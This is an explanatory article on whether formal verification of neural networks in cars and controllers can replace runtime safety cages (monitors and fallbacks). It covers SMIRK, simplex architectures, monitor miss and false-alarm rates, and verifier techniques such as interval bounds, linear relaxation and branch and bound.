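# Can safety-critical machine-learning functions rely on formal verification without a runtime safety cage?

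## What is a safety cage, and what would it mean to remove it?

A safety cage is a monitor that continuously checks a more complicated piece of software while it runs in a car, an aircraft or an industrial plant. When the cage detects a problem, it blocks the software's command or switches to a simpler fallback, such as braking or handing control to a person. Engineers also call it a safety monitor, a safety supervisor or runtime assurance. Cages appeal to engineers who work with machine learning because the usual checks on safety-critical software, such as reading the source code, do not carry over to a program whose behaviour comes from training on data.

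Formal verification, another response to the same difficulty, means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Whether such a proof could make the cage unnecessary depends on what the proof covers and what the cage does, and cages do quite different things.

### A brake that uses a camera

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues publish the full design of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians. It exists only in a driving simulator, and they stress that nobody should put it in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car, and the software computes the time to collision by dividing the distance to the object by the speed at which the gap is closing. When the result drops below four seconds, a neural network uses the latest camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. If the object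 is classified as a pedestrian, the car brakes at full power unless the cage blocks the signal.

The network is the learned function in this system, the part that got its behaviour from training. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$ (at the start, the pixels), forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear step. A common choice of step keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that the layer computes

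$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b)$$

where $W$ holds the weights and $b$ the constants. The list $h$ then becomes the input of the next layer. SMIRK uses an off-the-shelf object detector with 191 layers and about 7.5 million such parameters (its nonlinear step shrinks negative numbers instead of zeroing them). No engineer chose the parameters. A training procedure adjusted them until the outputs fitted a large set of labelled images, and nothing in the resulting list of numbers corresponds to a rule about pedestrians that a reviewer could read and approve.

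Every such function has an operational domain, the conditions in which its designers mean it to work. SMIRK's is deliberately narrow: single-lane country roads, clear daylight with the sun overhead, at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and no more than one pedestrian. Even within it, SMIRK can cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something that is not one, which the designers call ghost braking. They judged a missed pedestrian to be the more severe hazard but also the more controllable, since the driver can still brake but can do nothing about sudden full braking.

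To argue that a system like this is acceptable, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. The safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition in its minimal domain has 34 items. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk falls below what society tolerates. Standards use this idea to set integrity levels, which demand more rigour as the risk rises. On the general industrial scale, traffic lights might need SIL 1, the lowest level, and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4, the highest.

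### Trying some inputs, or covering all of them

Borg and colleagues relied on testing. For the complete braking system, they listed the variables that matter (the pedestrian's starting position, distance, speed, angle and clothing, and the car's speed), divided each into a few ranges, and got 2,430 combinations. They picked 25 scenarios so that every pair of ranges from different variables occurs together at least once. This is a sensible way to choose tests, but the results cover only the inputs tried, and extending them to the rest takes further argument. SMIRK's camera delivers 752 by 480 pixels, so even in greyscale, with 256 shades, the number of possible images has about 869,000 digits.

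Formal verification aims to prove that for every input $x$ in a set $X$, the output $f(x)$ lies in a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs. The precise description of $X$ and $Y$ is the specification. For a function that reads a handful of measurements, it can be short, for instance "whenever the gap to the car in front is under one second and closing, the output is a braking command". A proof would cover all of the infinitely many inputs that fit this description. For SMIRK, the ideal specification would be "whenever the image shows a pedestrian within 50 metres, the output is yes", but nobody has a formula for the set of images that show a pedestrian, so the difficulty starts before any proof is attempted. More practically, the SMIRK team said they stayed with tests because testing in 2022 was much more mature than formal verification for networks like theirs.

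### Two kinds of cage

One kind of cage checks the inputs to the learned function. The National Academies' committee says nobody can trust a learned model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, so the cage detects unfamiliar inputs, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection, and stops the system from acting on them. SMIRK does this with a second neural network, an autoencoder, which compresses the image into 1,024 numbers and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on familiar images, it tends to rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004, the cage treats the image as unfamiliar and withholds the braking signal.

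The other kind ignores familiarity and checks the output, or the state of the vehicle, against a safe envelope. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, trained a small network to follow another car on a motorway. It has four inputs (time headway, relative speed, own speed, own acceleration), three hidden layers of 50 units, and a single output between −1 for full braking and +1 for full throttle. That comes to about 5,400 parameters, against SMIRK's 7.5 million. Their cage calculates two quantities from the distance $x_{rel}$ to the car in front, the following car's speed $v$ and the relative speed $v_{rel}$:

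$$t_{hw} = \frac{x_{rel}}{v}, \qquad TTC = \frac{x_{rel}}{v_{rel}}$$

The second is the time to collision again. It is not enough alone. Two cars 15 metres apart, both at 30 metres per second, are not closing at all, so by that measure there is no danger, yet the headway is half a second and the driver behind could not react if the front car braked hard. When either quantity passes a threshold, the cage sets a minimum amount of braking $y_{sc}$, and the car executes

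$$y = \min(y_{nn},\, y_{sc})$$

where $y_{nn}$ is the network's own output. If the network already brakes hard enough, the cage changes nothing.

The SMIRK cage can only cancel braking, because it acts only after the network has reported a pedestrian. Without it, the car would brake more often for pedestrians who aren't there, but it would miss no more real ones and might miss fewer, since the cage can also reject a real pedestrian. The car-following cage, by contrast, can only add braking, and without it the car would sometimes brake too late. Removing a safety cage therefore does not necessarily lead to more collisions.

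Real designs mix the two kinds. SMIRK's cage also contains a rule engine that checks whether detections are plausible; for example, a pedestrian should not be in mid-air. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors for learned functions into three groups. The first checks whether the system is still inside its operational domain, and the second checks whether the input resembles the training data. The third, called out-of-model-scope monitors, looks for inputs on which this particular network is likely to fail. This group exists because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly but fail on one that resembles its training data.

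They distinguish all three from the traditional safety monitor, which checks a formalised safety property and needs an independent way to measure the relevant state. Distance and speed are easy to measure independently, but there is often no good way to check whether something is a pedestrian without using another neural network.

### The bargain, and where it came from

The term comes from automotive engineers' concerns about complex software in general. *Safe automotive software* (Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues, 2011) discussed driver-assistance systems so complex that certifying them under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard then about to appear, might be impossible. It proposed an architecture with "adaptive software safety cages", which would make formal verification applicable and lower the safety requirements on the control system. Cages and formal verification were therefore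 meant to be used together from the start, since a small monitor is far easier to prove correct than the large function it guards.

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety cage that divides possible situations into a valid area and an invalid one. The cage triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop, when the function is about to enter the invalid area. ISO 26262 grades functions from ASIL A to ASIL D according to how often people are exposed to the hazard, how well a driver could control it and how bad the outcome would be. Anything below A needs only ordinary quality management. With a cage, the manufacturer can develop the complex control function under ordinary quality management and the much simpler cage to a high ASIL. Kuutti and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neural networks, arguing that engineers can relax the validation of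 the network if they can validate the cage with high assurance.

A safety cage is attractive because of the gap between the error rates of machine-learning components and the failure rates expected of critical subsystems. According to the National Academies, an error rate of 5 per cent on a standard image-recognition benchmark is considered excellent, while critical subsystems are expected to achieve failure rates below $10^{-9}$. SMIRK's requirements allow the network to miss up to 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. An error rate per image and a failure rate for a whole subsystem are different quantities, but the gap is too large to be closed by a change of units.

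Relying on a safety cage for high integrity assumes that the cage is simple. The car-following cage is simple, with only two divisions and some thresholds. SMIRK's anomaly detector, however, is itself a trained network with a hand-picked threshold, so an assessor who distrusts the pedestrian detector has most of the same reasons to distrust the anomaly detector. High integrity therefore remains to be shown for cages that check inputs.

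In *Safety Engineering for Autonomous Vehicles*, Adler, Feth and Schneider (2016) developed the output-checking version of the cage, which they call a safety supervisor. They first identify the most critical combinations of behaviour and situation, such as accelerating when a slower vehicle is close in front, and then build a supervisor tailored to each. Because of this tailoring, a different system may need a different cage.

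Much of the input-checking version comes from SMILE, a Swedish project involving the research institute RISE, both Volvo companies and two engineering firms. The 2018 review by Borg and colleagues reports the project's first phase, which combined a survey of 64 papers, six workshops with industry and a questionnaire that 49 practitioners answered in the summer of 2017. In the papers, formal methods were among the most frequently proposed solutions, along with control theory and probabilistic methods. The practitioners preferred simulated test cases, which 18 of the 49 rated "extremely" promising.

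That contrast is mild. Formal methods and simulation got the same median rating, "moderately promising", and differed mainly in that fewer respondents gave formal methods the top mark. The respondents were also a convenience sample, recruited partly through LinkedIn, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning. The survey is therefore weak evidence about which method works. A finding from the literature review has held up better. None of the proposed solutions addressed the problem of specifying requirements, and formal verification can't prove anything without a specification.

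The workshops favoured a cage that would check the network's input for novelty and, when the risk of error grew too high, redirect control to a "safe track" without machine learning. The next phase, from 2017 to 2019, aimed to build such a cage for perception, according to the *SMILE II* page of Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency that funded the work. The phase after that produced SMIRK.

### Three things "no cage" could mean

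Suppose somebody does prove a property of the learned function. What could the manufacturer then take out?

The output check is the best candidate for removal. Let $S(x)$ be the set of commands that are safe on input $x$. If $f(x)$ is proven to lie in $S(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$, and the software in the car computes the same $f$, then a monitor that tests exactly this condition will never intervene on an input from $X$, and removing it changes nothing for those inputs. For the car-following network, the condition is already specified because the cage implements it. The car must brake at least as hard as $y_{sc}$.

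A proof about the network does not, however, justify dropping the input check unless $X$ already contains everything the sensors can deliver. The theorem covers only inputs in $X$, and whether the next input is in $X$ depends on the road, not on the network. An input check is one way to find out. If the input is four bounded numbers, $X$ could conceivably contain every possible input. With a camera, that would mean specifying the right output for every possible image, including the snow and glare that SMIRK's designers excluded.

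The most radical version is to have no runtime monitoring. The evidence must then also cover failures unrelated to the network's mathematics. If a faulty radar gives a headway of three seconds when the true value is one, the input is ordinary and the network's response to it is provably correct, but the car is still too close. Supporting this version would require evidence about the whole vehicle, including its sensors and computing hardware.

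There are three main positions on the question:

- **The cage is permanent.** Dario and colleagues call runtime monitoring "essential" for machine learning in safety-critical domains. The National Academies' committee argues that a learned system in an open environment will inevitably meet something new, and so needs a way to detect novelty.
- **Proof suffices for some functions.** The natural candidates are small controllers with a few measured inputs and a safety property that fits in a formula. A pedestrian detector is not one of them.
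- **Operating statistics can replace both.** On this view a fleet that has driven far enough with few enough accidents has demonstrated its safety directly, whatever is or is not inside the software. The usual yardstick is a "positive risk balance", a term that appears in industry guidance published by BMW Group and means, roughly, less harm than human drivers would cause.

The first two conflict less than they seem to, because someone can consistently hold both that a car will always need to check its inputs and that a proof could make the output check on a small controller redundant.

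## What does a safety cage add, and how well do cages work?

The usual argument for a permanent cage starts from the simplex architecture, which control engineers first used to test complex new controllers on equipment they could not risk crashing. It pairs a capable controller whose safety nobody can guarantee with a simple one that engineers can analyse, and adds a switch between them.

### Handing over control and taking it back

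In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built such a system around a small neural network that balances a pendulum upright on the end of a rotating arm. They acknowledge that the task doesn't strictly require a neural network, but the example is small enough to show every part of the system.

The network is the advanced controller. It has 769 parameters, reads four numbers (two angles and two angular velocities) and sets the motor voltage. The baseline controller is a single line of arithmetic that multiplies each number's deviation from its target by a fixed gain and adds up the results. Textbook methods for choosing the gains ensure that it steadies the pendulum near the upright position. If the pendulum has already tipped too far, though, the baseline controller cannot save it either, so the designers had to find the states from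 which it can. They approximated this recoverable region by an ellipsoid meant to lie inside it,

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\,x : x^{\top} P x < 1\,\}$$

where $x$ is the list of four numbers and $P$ a fixed matrix.

Every two milliseconds, the decision module checks $x^{\top} P x$. While the value stays below 1, the network keeps control. When it reaches 1, the module switches to the baseline controller, which brings the pendulum back towards upright. The network regains control only when the value drops below 0.1, because with a threshold such as 0.99 the two controllers might alternate rapidly.

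The safety argument does not depend on the network. Inside $\mathcal{R}$ the baseline controller can always rescue the pendulum, and at the edge of $\mathcal{R}$ the module switches control to it. Engineers therefore have to prove only that the baseline controller works from everywhere in $\mathcal{R}$ and that the module switches in time. The argument would still hold if they replaced the network with one that had a billion parameters, or with a random-number generator. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which recommends simplex for learned controllers, describes a fundamental asymmetry in which the baseline controller does not have to match what the advanced one can do.

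The cage could switch too late, because one bad command between two checks could carry the pendulum from inside $\mathcal{R}$ to a state beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous design would predict the state one step ahead and test the prediction. They left this out because computing time was short, the ellipsoid is a cautious estimate, and the problem never came up in their experiments. They also checked the ellipsoid by sampling its boundary in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, which, as they note, gives no absolute guarantee. Even with four measured numbers and a standard laboratory pendulum, they tested some of what the safety argument needs them to prove. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that simplex designs in general have this limitation, since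 the switching logic can only be as good as the description of the recoverable region. The system falls back needlessly if engineers draw the region too small, and too late if they draw it too large.

For cars, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, carried out the proof in a formal logic, with the advanced controller as a black box. Their switching condition comes from responsibility-sensitive safety, a method that gives each driving situation a condition to maintain and a response for when it is about to fail. For a car following another, the condition is that the gap exceeds

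$$d = \max\left(0,\; \frac{v_r + u}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right), \qquad u = v_r + a\rho$$

The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $B$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$, reaches the speed $u$, and only then brakes at a comfortable rate $b$. If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the response time is one second, and $a$, $b$ and $B$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 103 metres. When the real gap shrinks to the safe gap, the baseline controller takes over and brakes.

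If the theorem's assumptions hold, the rear car will not hit the front one, whatever the advanced controller does. If the front car can in fact brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe gap is 114 metres and the proof for 103 metres does not apply. The positions and speeds used in the formula must also be the true ones.

Eberhart and colleagues also deal with recovery. A car that may return to its advanced controller could switch between it and the fallback forever and never arrive, so they limit the number of switches or add a timer. They also use more than one level of fallback. In their main example, a car has to cross several lanes and stop at a chosen point on the hard shoulder. The preferred controller is proven to get it there if all the other vehicles hold a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, the car falls back on the distance rule, which drops the goal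 of reaching the stopping point and guarantees only that the car will not hit a vehicle ahead. This guarantee also requires the vehicles behind to keep their own distance.

### How much the cage has to catch

Suppose a function fails dangerously $\lambda$ times per hour and the cage misses a share $m$ of those failures. The system then fails dangerously $\lambda m$ times per hour. If $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and the target for the system is $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, the cage can miss at most 1 failure in 1,000 ($m = 10^{-3}$). A cage that misses 5 per cent leaves a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, fifty times the target. Without a cage, the function's own failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 to meet the target.

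This leaves out the harm that the cage does. If it intervenes needlessly $\varphi$ times per hour, and a share $h$ of those interventions is dangerous, the total becomes

$$\lambda m + \varphi h$$

Suppose one in 1,000 needless emergency stops leads to a dangerous situation, for instance because the driver behind is too close. To keep the rate of dangerous situations from needless stops alone down to $10^{-7}$ per hour, the cage can intervene needlessly at most once in 10,000 hours, which is more than a year of non-stop driving. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 360 million checks in that time. It also has to catch 999 of every 1,000 real failures, and adjusting the threshold to improve one of these rates normally worsens the other.

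### Checking a camera without knowing the answer

The pendulum's decision module gets the angles from sensors. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) points out that a monitor for a pedestrian detector, by contrast, can look for errors only indirectly, because the ground truth (whether there really is a pedestrian) is unavailable while the car is driving. The monitor can compare the detector's result with another sensor, physical common sense or the previous frames, or it can look for unusual activity inside the network.

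A network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks classified about 4,000 of these as digits with a confidence between 0.95 and 1.

Much research has therefore gone into out-of-distribution detection, the approach behind SMIRK's autoencoder. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong goal, because a network can misjudge familiar inputs and judge unfamiliar ones correctly. One of their networks misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. When they brightened test images by a factor of two, it still classified 80 per cent of them correctly.

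To see how much this matters, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, which is easy because the experimenter knows which test images come from elsewhere. They paired two types of network with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which contained new kinds of object, degraded pictures or deliberate attacks, and counted how many of the network's errors the detector caught. It did best on new kinds of object, but even there it missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most experiments. It missed more errors on degraded and attacked images, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. Better detection of unfamiliar images cannot fix this, because the simulated detector was already perfect.

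They also tested a real monitor, which records the range of values that familiar images produce in one layer of the network and rejects a prediction when the values fall outside that range. On average it caught 75 per cent of the errors, or 77 per cent once they had removed misclassified images from the data used to set the ranges. About a third of the predictions it rejected were correct. These error rates are per image and do not convert directly into dangerous failures per hour, because a car sees the same pedestrian in many frames and some errors, such as mistaking a tree for a street lamp, are harmless. But a miss rate of 23 per cent is far above 0.1 per cent, and errors tend to occur together in successive frames of the same scene.

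Newer monitors increasingly target errors directly, especially missed objects. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed pedestrian produces no output, so the planning software has no sign that anything is wrong. Its monitor, built for detectors that use LiDAR (a laser scanner), tracks the detector's internal activity over several frames and separates failures from successes better than an otherwise identical monitor that sees one frame at a time. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds a second, general-purpose vision model because the detector's internal signals can look normal even when it has missed a person.

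*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports one of the better published results. Its monitor caught 29 of 31 cases in which a pedestrian detector had failed silently, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. That is a miss rate of 6.5 per cent, but with samples this small, the true miss rate could be as high as 21 per cent and the true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 per cent of scenarios. In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

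Monitors that watch the traffic situation have the same problem. *EvoEye* (2026) compares several of them at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A rule based on time to collision, which Kuutti and colleagues used in their car-following cage, caught none of the unsafe scenarios in one test set and 1.6 per cent in the other. A learned monitor did much better, but it detected only 34.7 per cent when an alarm required ten consecutive warnings, a natural way to suppress false alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors on a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. Conventional safety monitors flagged between zero and four of nine unsafe plans. The paper proposes checking whether the plan matches the reasoning, which can help, but five of the unsafe plans did match their reasoning.

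A monitor can also reach a miss rate of zero by intervening much more often than necessary. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses a rule that stops a robot when a person is too close to its path. In an earlier laboratory study with one participant, the rule missed no dangerous frame, but 65 per cent of frames were false positives. The rule used only the person's distance to the side, not the distance ahead, so it stopped the robot even when the person was far away. Even this cautious rule cannot react to a person the camera software does not detect.

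Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and found that current research does not definitively show how well safety monitors work. Papers use different tests and contradict each other. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, several methods that had looked good in their original publications gave unsatisfactory results.

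Some of this comes from what the tests measure. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) note that monitors are software too and need testing, and suggest that a monitor could be tested by checking whether it flags artificially altered images. This test is convenient, but by Guérin and colleagues' argument it measures the wrong thing, because a monitor could pass it and still miss errors on ordinary images.

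Combining monitors with different weaknesses should help. For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, Dario and colleagues put three monitors in sequence. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude, one checks simple image properties such as brightness, and one checks the network's internal values. The position check is a set of plain rules that engineers could verify and certify, but it cannot detect fog or blur, because neither changes the aircraft's position. The benefit of three monitors over one depends on whether they fail on the same inputs.

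### Blind spots in common

The $m$ in the arithmetic is the share of the function's failures that the cage misses, which can differ a lot from the cage's overall miss rate. Suppose fog makes up 1 per cent of driving time but causes 10 per cent of the function's dangerous failures, and the cage misses 1 hazard in 10 in fog and 1 in 10,000 otherwise. Averaged over driving time, the cage misses about 1 in 900, which looks nearly good enough. But because the function also fails more often in fog, the cage misses about 1 in 100 of the function's failures, which leaves a rate of $10^{-6}$, ten times the target.

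The two components are likely to share weaknesses when they use the same image or learned from the same data, as the detector and the autoencoder in SMIRK do. Cross-checking with a different sensor can help. Ferreira and colleagues consider such checks powerful for geometric questions, such as whether anything is there at all, but of little use for purely semantic ones. A laser can detect an obstacle without showing whether it is a pedestrian, and a car that stopped for every obstacle would make little progress.

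Even a cage with its own sensor and no learned parts does not have a fixed $m$. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a network to drive in the CARLA driving simulator and saved it at five stages of training. They ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, with and without a conventional monitor that tracked obstacles with LiDAR and triggered emergency braking. The monitor was the same for all five versions.

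In normal traffic, the second version alone crashed 0.50 times per kilometre. The monitor prevented 76 per cent of those crashes, which left 0.120 per kilometre. The fifth version alone crashed only 0.29 times per kilometre, but the monitor prevented just 57 per cent of those crashes, which left 0.125. Better training had therefore reduced only the crashes that the monitor could already prevent, while those it could not prevent became slightly more common. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version had 26 per cent fewer crashes than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more when both did.

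The manufacturer therefore has to assess the function and the cage together again each time it retrains the network. Measuring the function's failure rate and the cage's coverage separately, then multiplying, would take far less testing than measuring the accident rate of the whole car, but Terrosi and colleagues call that solution "illusory". Applying the coverage measured on the second version to the fifth would predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over traffic conditions. The simulation gave 0.174, so the prediction is 39 per cent too low.

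The simulated car was far too unsafe by real standards for its numbers to apply to a product. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that the effect exists, and say they cannot tell how common it is. Every version of the car was safer with the monitor than without it. The experiment made the monitor's task easier in one respect. It let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so false alarms could not cause accidents.

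### When the fallback is the hazard

The monitor often raised false alarms. It did so in 0.4 to 1 per cent of the simulation steps that needed no intervention, or two to six times a minute at ten steps a second. A real car that braked hard that often would be undriveable, and cars behind it would hit it. Terrosi and colleagues point out that a better network might make this worse if it learns bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard.

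A safety cage also needs a safe action to take when its monitor correctly raises an alarm. The pendulum has a good baseline controller because four measured numbers are enough to balance it. Ferreira and colleagues observe that for complex systems that rely on cameras, it is hard to design even a simple controller without machine learning, so designers usually fall back on emergency braking or the human driver. Emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Handing over to a driver is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and alarms often come in such situations. Most research on monitors does not examine what should happen after the alarm.

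### How much credit a cage deserves

The best reason to keep a cage anyway is that it can respond to faults nobody listed in advance, as long as their effects show up in something it measures. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that drives down a corridor. Its network runs in one virtual machine (a walled-off section of the computer) and its cage in another, which has no internet access and relies only on LiDAR distances. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the cage triggered a safety stop within a tenth of a second. Then they simulated an attack that doubled the speed commands after the network had computed them. The cage limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course. A proof about the network would have remained true during the attack but would not have helped, because the fault was outside the network.

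A cage like this is also small enough to examine. The rover's safety rule uses three distances and a few speed limits, and the pendulum's check takes less than half a microsecond. But the rover's cage runs on large software, Linux and the widely used robotics framework ROS2. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because of its intricate code. An assessor who wants to rely on the cage has to examine that software too.

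A safety case can give a lot of credit to a cage that checks measured distances and speeds, if the cage's assumptions about braking and sensors hold and it has a safe fallback. No published result for cages that assess camera images comes near the 1 miss in 1,000 that the example requires, so a safety case that assumes this rate would lack published evidence for it.

The same arithmetic gives the improvement a function would need to be as safe without its cage as with it. A cage that catches 95 per cent of dangerous failures cuts their rate by a factor of 20, so the function would have to become 20 times safer to make up for losing it. The monitor in the driving simulation caught 57 per cent, which cuts the rate by a factor of 2.3. A small improvement in the function could make up for losing such a weak cage, but a function that fails $10^{-4}$ times per hour would miss the target by a factor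 of several hundred with the cage and by a factor of 1,000 without it.

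## How is a property of a neural network proved, and how large a network can be handled?

In the earlier example, a function without its safety cage had to become 1,000 times safer to meet its target. Better training alone is unlikely to achieve that. A proof, by contrast, rules out one stated kind of failure for every input it covers.

A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. Given a network and a specification, it has to show that every input in the set $X$ leads to an output in the acceptable set $Y$. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that, in practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. If it finds one, the property is false. If it can show that none exists, the property holds. It may also get stuck or run out of time,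 in which case the answer is "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it decides every property given enough time. Safety depends on soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "unknown" for every property would be sound.

### Why nobody checks the cases one by one

Much of the theory concerns networks whose nonlinear step is $\max(0, z)$, called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Each unit is either on and outputs its sum $z$, or off and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network becomes one linear formula, and finding its lowest value over a box of inputs is routine.

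Some units don't add cases, because $z$ stays positive, or stays negative, for every input in $X$. Each of the other units, called undecided, doubles the number of cases. The car-following network of Kuutti and colleagues has 150 hidden units. If all of them were undecided ReLUs, there would be $2^{150}$ cases, a 46-digit number.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks by showing that a verifier could solve 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, a problem known to be hard, the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems built from random 3-SAT puzzles. Each puzzle is converted into a network with one hidden layer, and a counterexample exists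 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

So nobody should expect a verifier to be fast on every network unless the thousands of other problems in the same class also turn out to have fast algorithms. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It doesn't limit the size of network a verifier can handle, or rule out a quick proof for a particular network that was trained for an ordinary purpose rather than to encode a puzzle. It does help explain why the two possible answers take such different amounts of computation to confirm. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, while proving that none exists may require dealing with an enormous number of cases.

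### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The task is to prove that $y$ is never below −0.25.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper limits layer by layer. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and so does $h_1$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The lower limit on the output is the lowest $h_1$ minus the highest $h_2$, or −1. This is below −0.25, so the method fails to prove the property.

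The bound of −1 doesn't refute the property, though, because it pairs $h_1 = 0$ with $h_2 = 1$, and no input produces both. The first unit is zero only when both inputs are zero, and then the second unit is zero as well. Intervals lose this information because they treat the two units as independent. The bounds can become much looser in deep networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds inside a network with intervals to save memory. This moved the output bounds by up to 5.6 with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 with six layers.

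A linear relaxation keeps the connection to the inputs by limiting $h_2$ with a straight line instead of a number. If a unit's sum $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l)$$

The line on the right joins the two ends of the unit's bent graph. Here $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so $h_2 \le (x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$. The other unit needs no line, because its sum is never negative and $h_1$ is simply $x_1 + x_2$. Putting the two together gives

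$$y \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} \;=\; \frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{3x_2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The right-hand side has its minimum, −0.5, when both inputs are zero. This bound is tighter than −1 but still not enough. The remaining slack comes from the gap between the line and the bend at $z = 0$, where the unit's true output is 0 but the line allows 0.5.

Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem and bounding each part separately. If $x_1 - x_2$ is zero or more, the unit is on, $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the output is $y = 2x_2$, which is at least 0. If $x_1 - x_2$ is zero or less, the unit is off and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is again at least 0. The two cases cover every input, so $y$ never falls below 0 and the property holds.

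On a large network, a verifier splits a branch only when its bounds are too loose to settle it. If a branch is settled after 20 splits, the verifier skips all combinations of the remaining units below it. A complete verifier can therefore finish on a network with far too many cases to check one by one, but it can also fail to finish if the bounds stay loose until nearly every unit is fixed.

The verifier could have split the inputs instead. If it cuts the range of $x_1$ at 0.25 and 0.5 and draws a new line for each of the three pieces, the lower bounds are −0.2, −0.15 and about −0.17. These bounds prove the property, even though the unit remains undecided in all three pieces and none of the bounds reaches the true minimum of 0. Splitting inputs suits controllers that read only a few measurements. Halving every input range once produces 16 boxes for four inputs, but for a 32-by-32-pixel colour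 image, which has 3,072 input values, the number of boxes has 925 digits.

### From the example to a working verifier

The strongest verifier of recent years, α,β-CROWN, automates these steps. Its core method, CROWN, works backwards from the output and replaces each undecided unit with a line until only the original inputs remain. Each undecided unit also needs a line below its graph, which can have any slope between 0 and 1. The α part tunes these slopes to get the best bound. This would not have helped in the example, where $h_2$ enters with a minus sign and only the upper line matters. The β part includes the on-or-off decisions from branching in the bounds, which lets a graphics processor work on thousands of branches in parallel.

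Verifiers usually run faster checks before they branch. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the program first computes interval and CROWN bounds, which may prove the property, and runs an attack, which may find a counterexample. The attack starts from some input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that makes the output worse. The program uses branch and bound, with a limit of 600 seconds, only for properties that neither step settles.

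Other families of verifier meet the same obstacle in a different notation. Mixed-integer programming, a standard tool for scheduling and logistics, describes the undecided unit with a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$h_2 \ge 0, \qquad h_2 \ge x_1 - x_2, \qquad h_2 \le x_1 - x_2 + 1 - a, \qquad h_2 \le a$$

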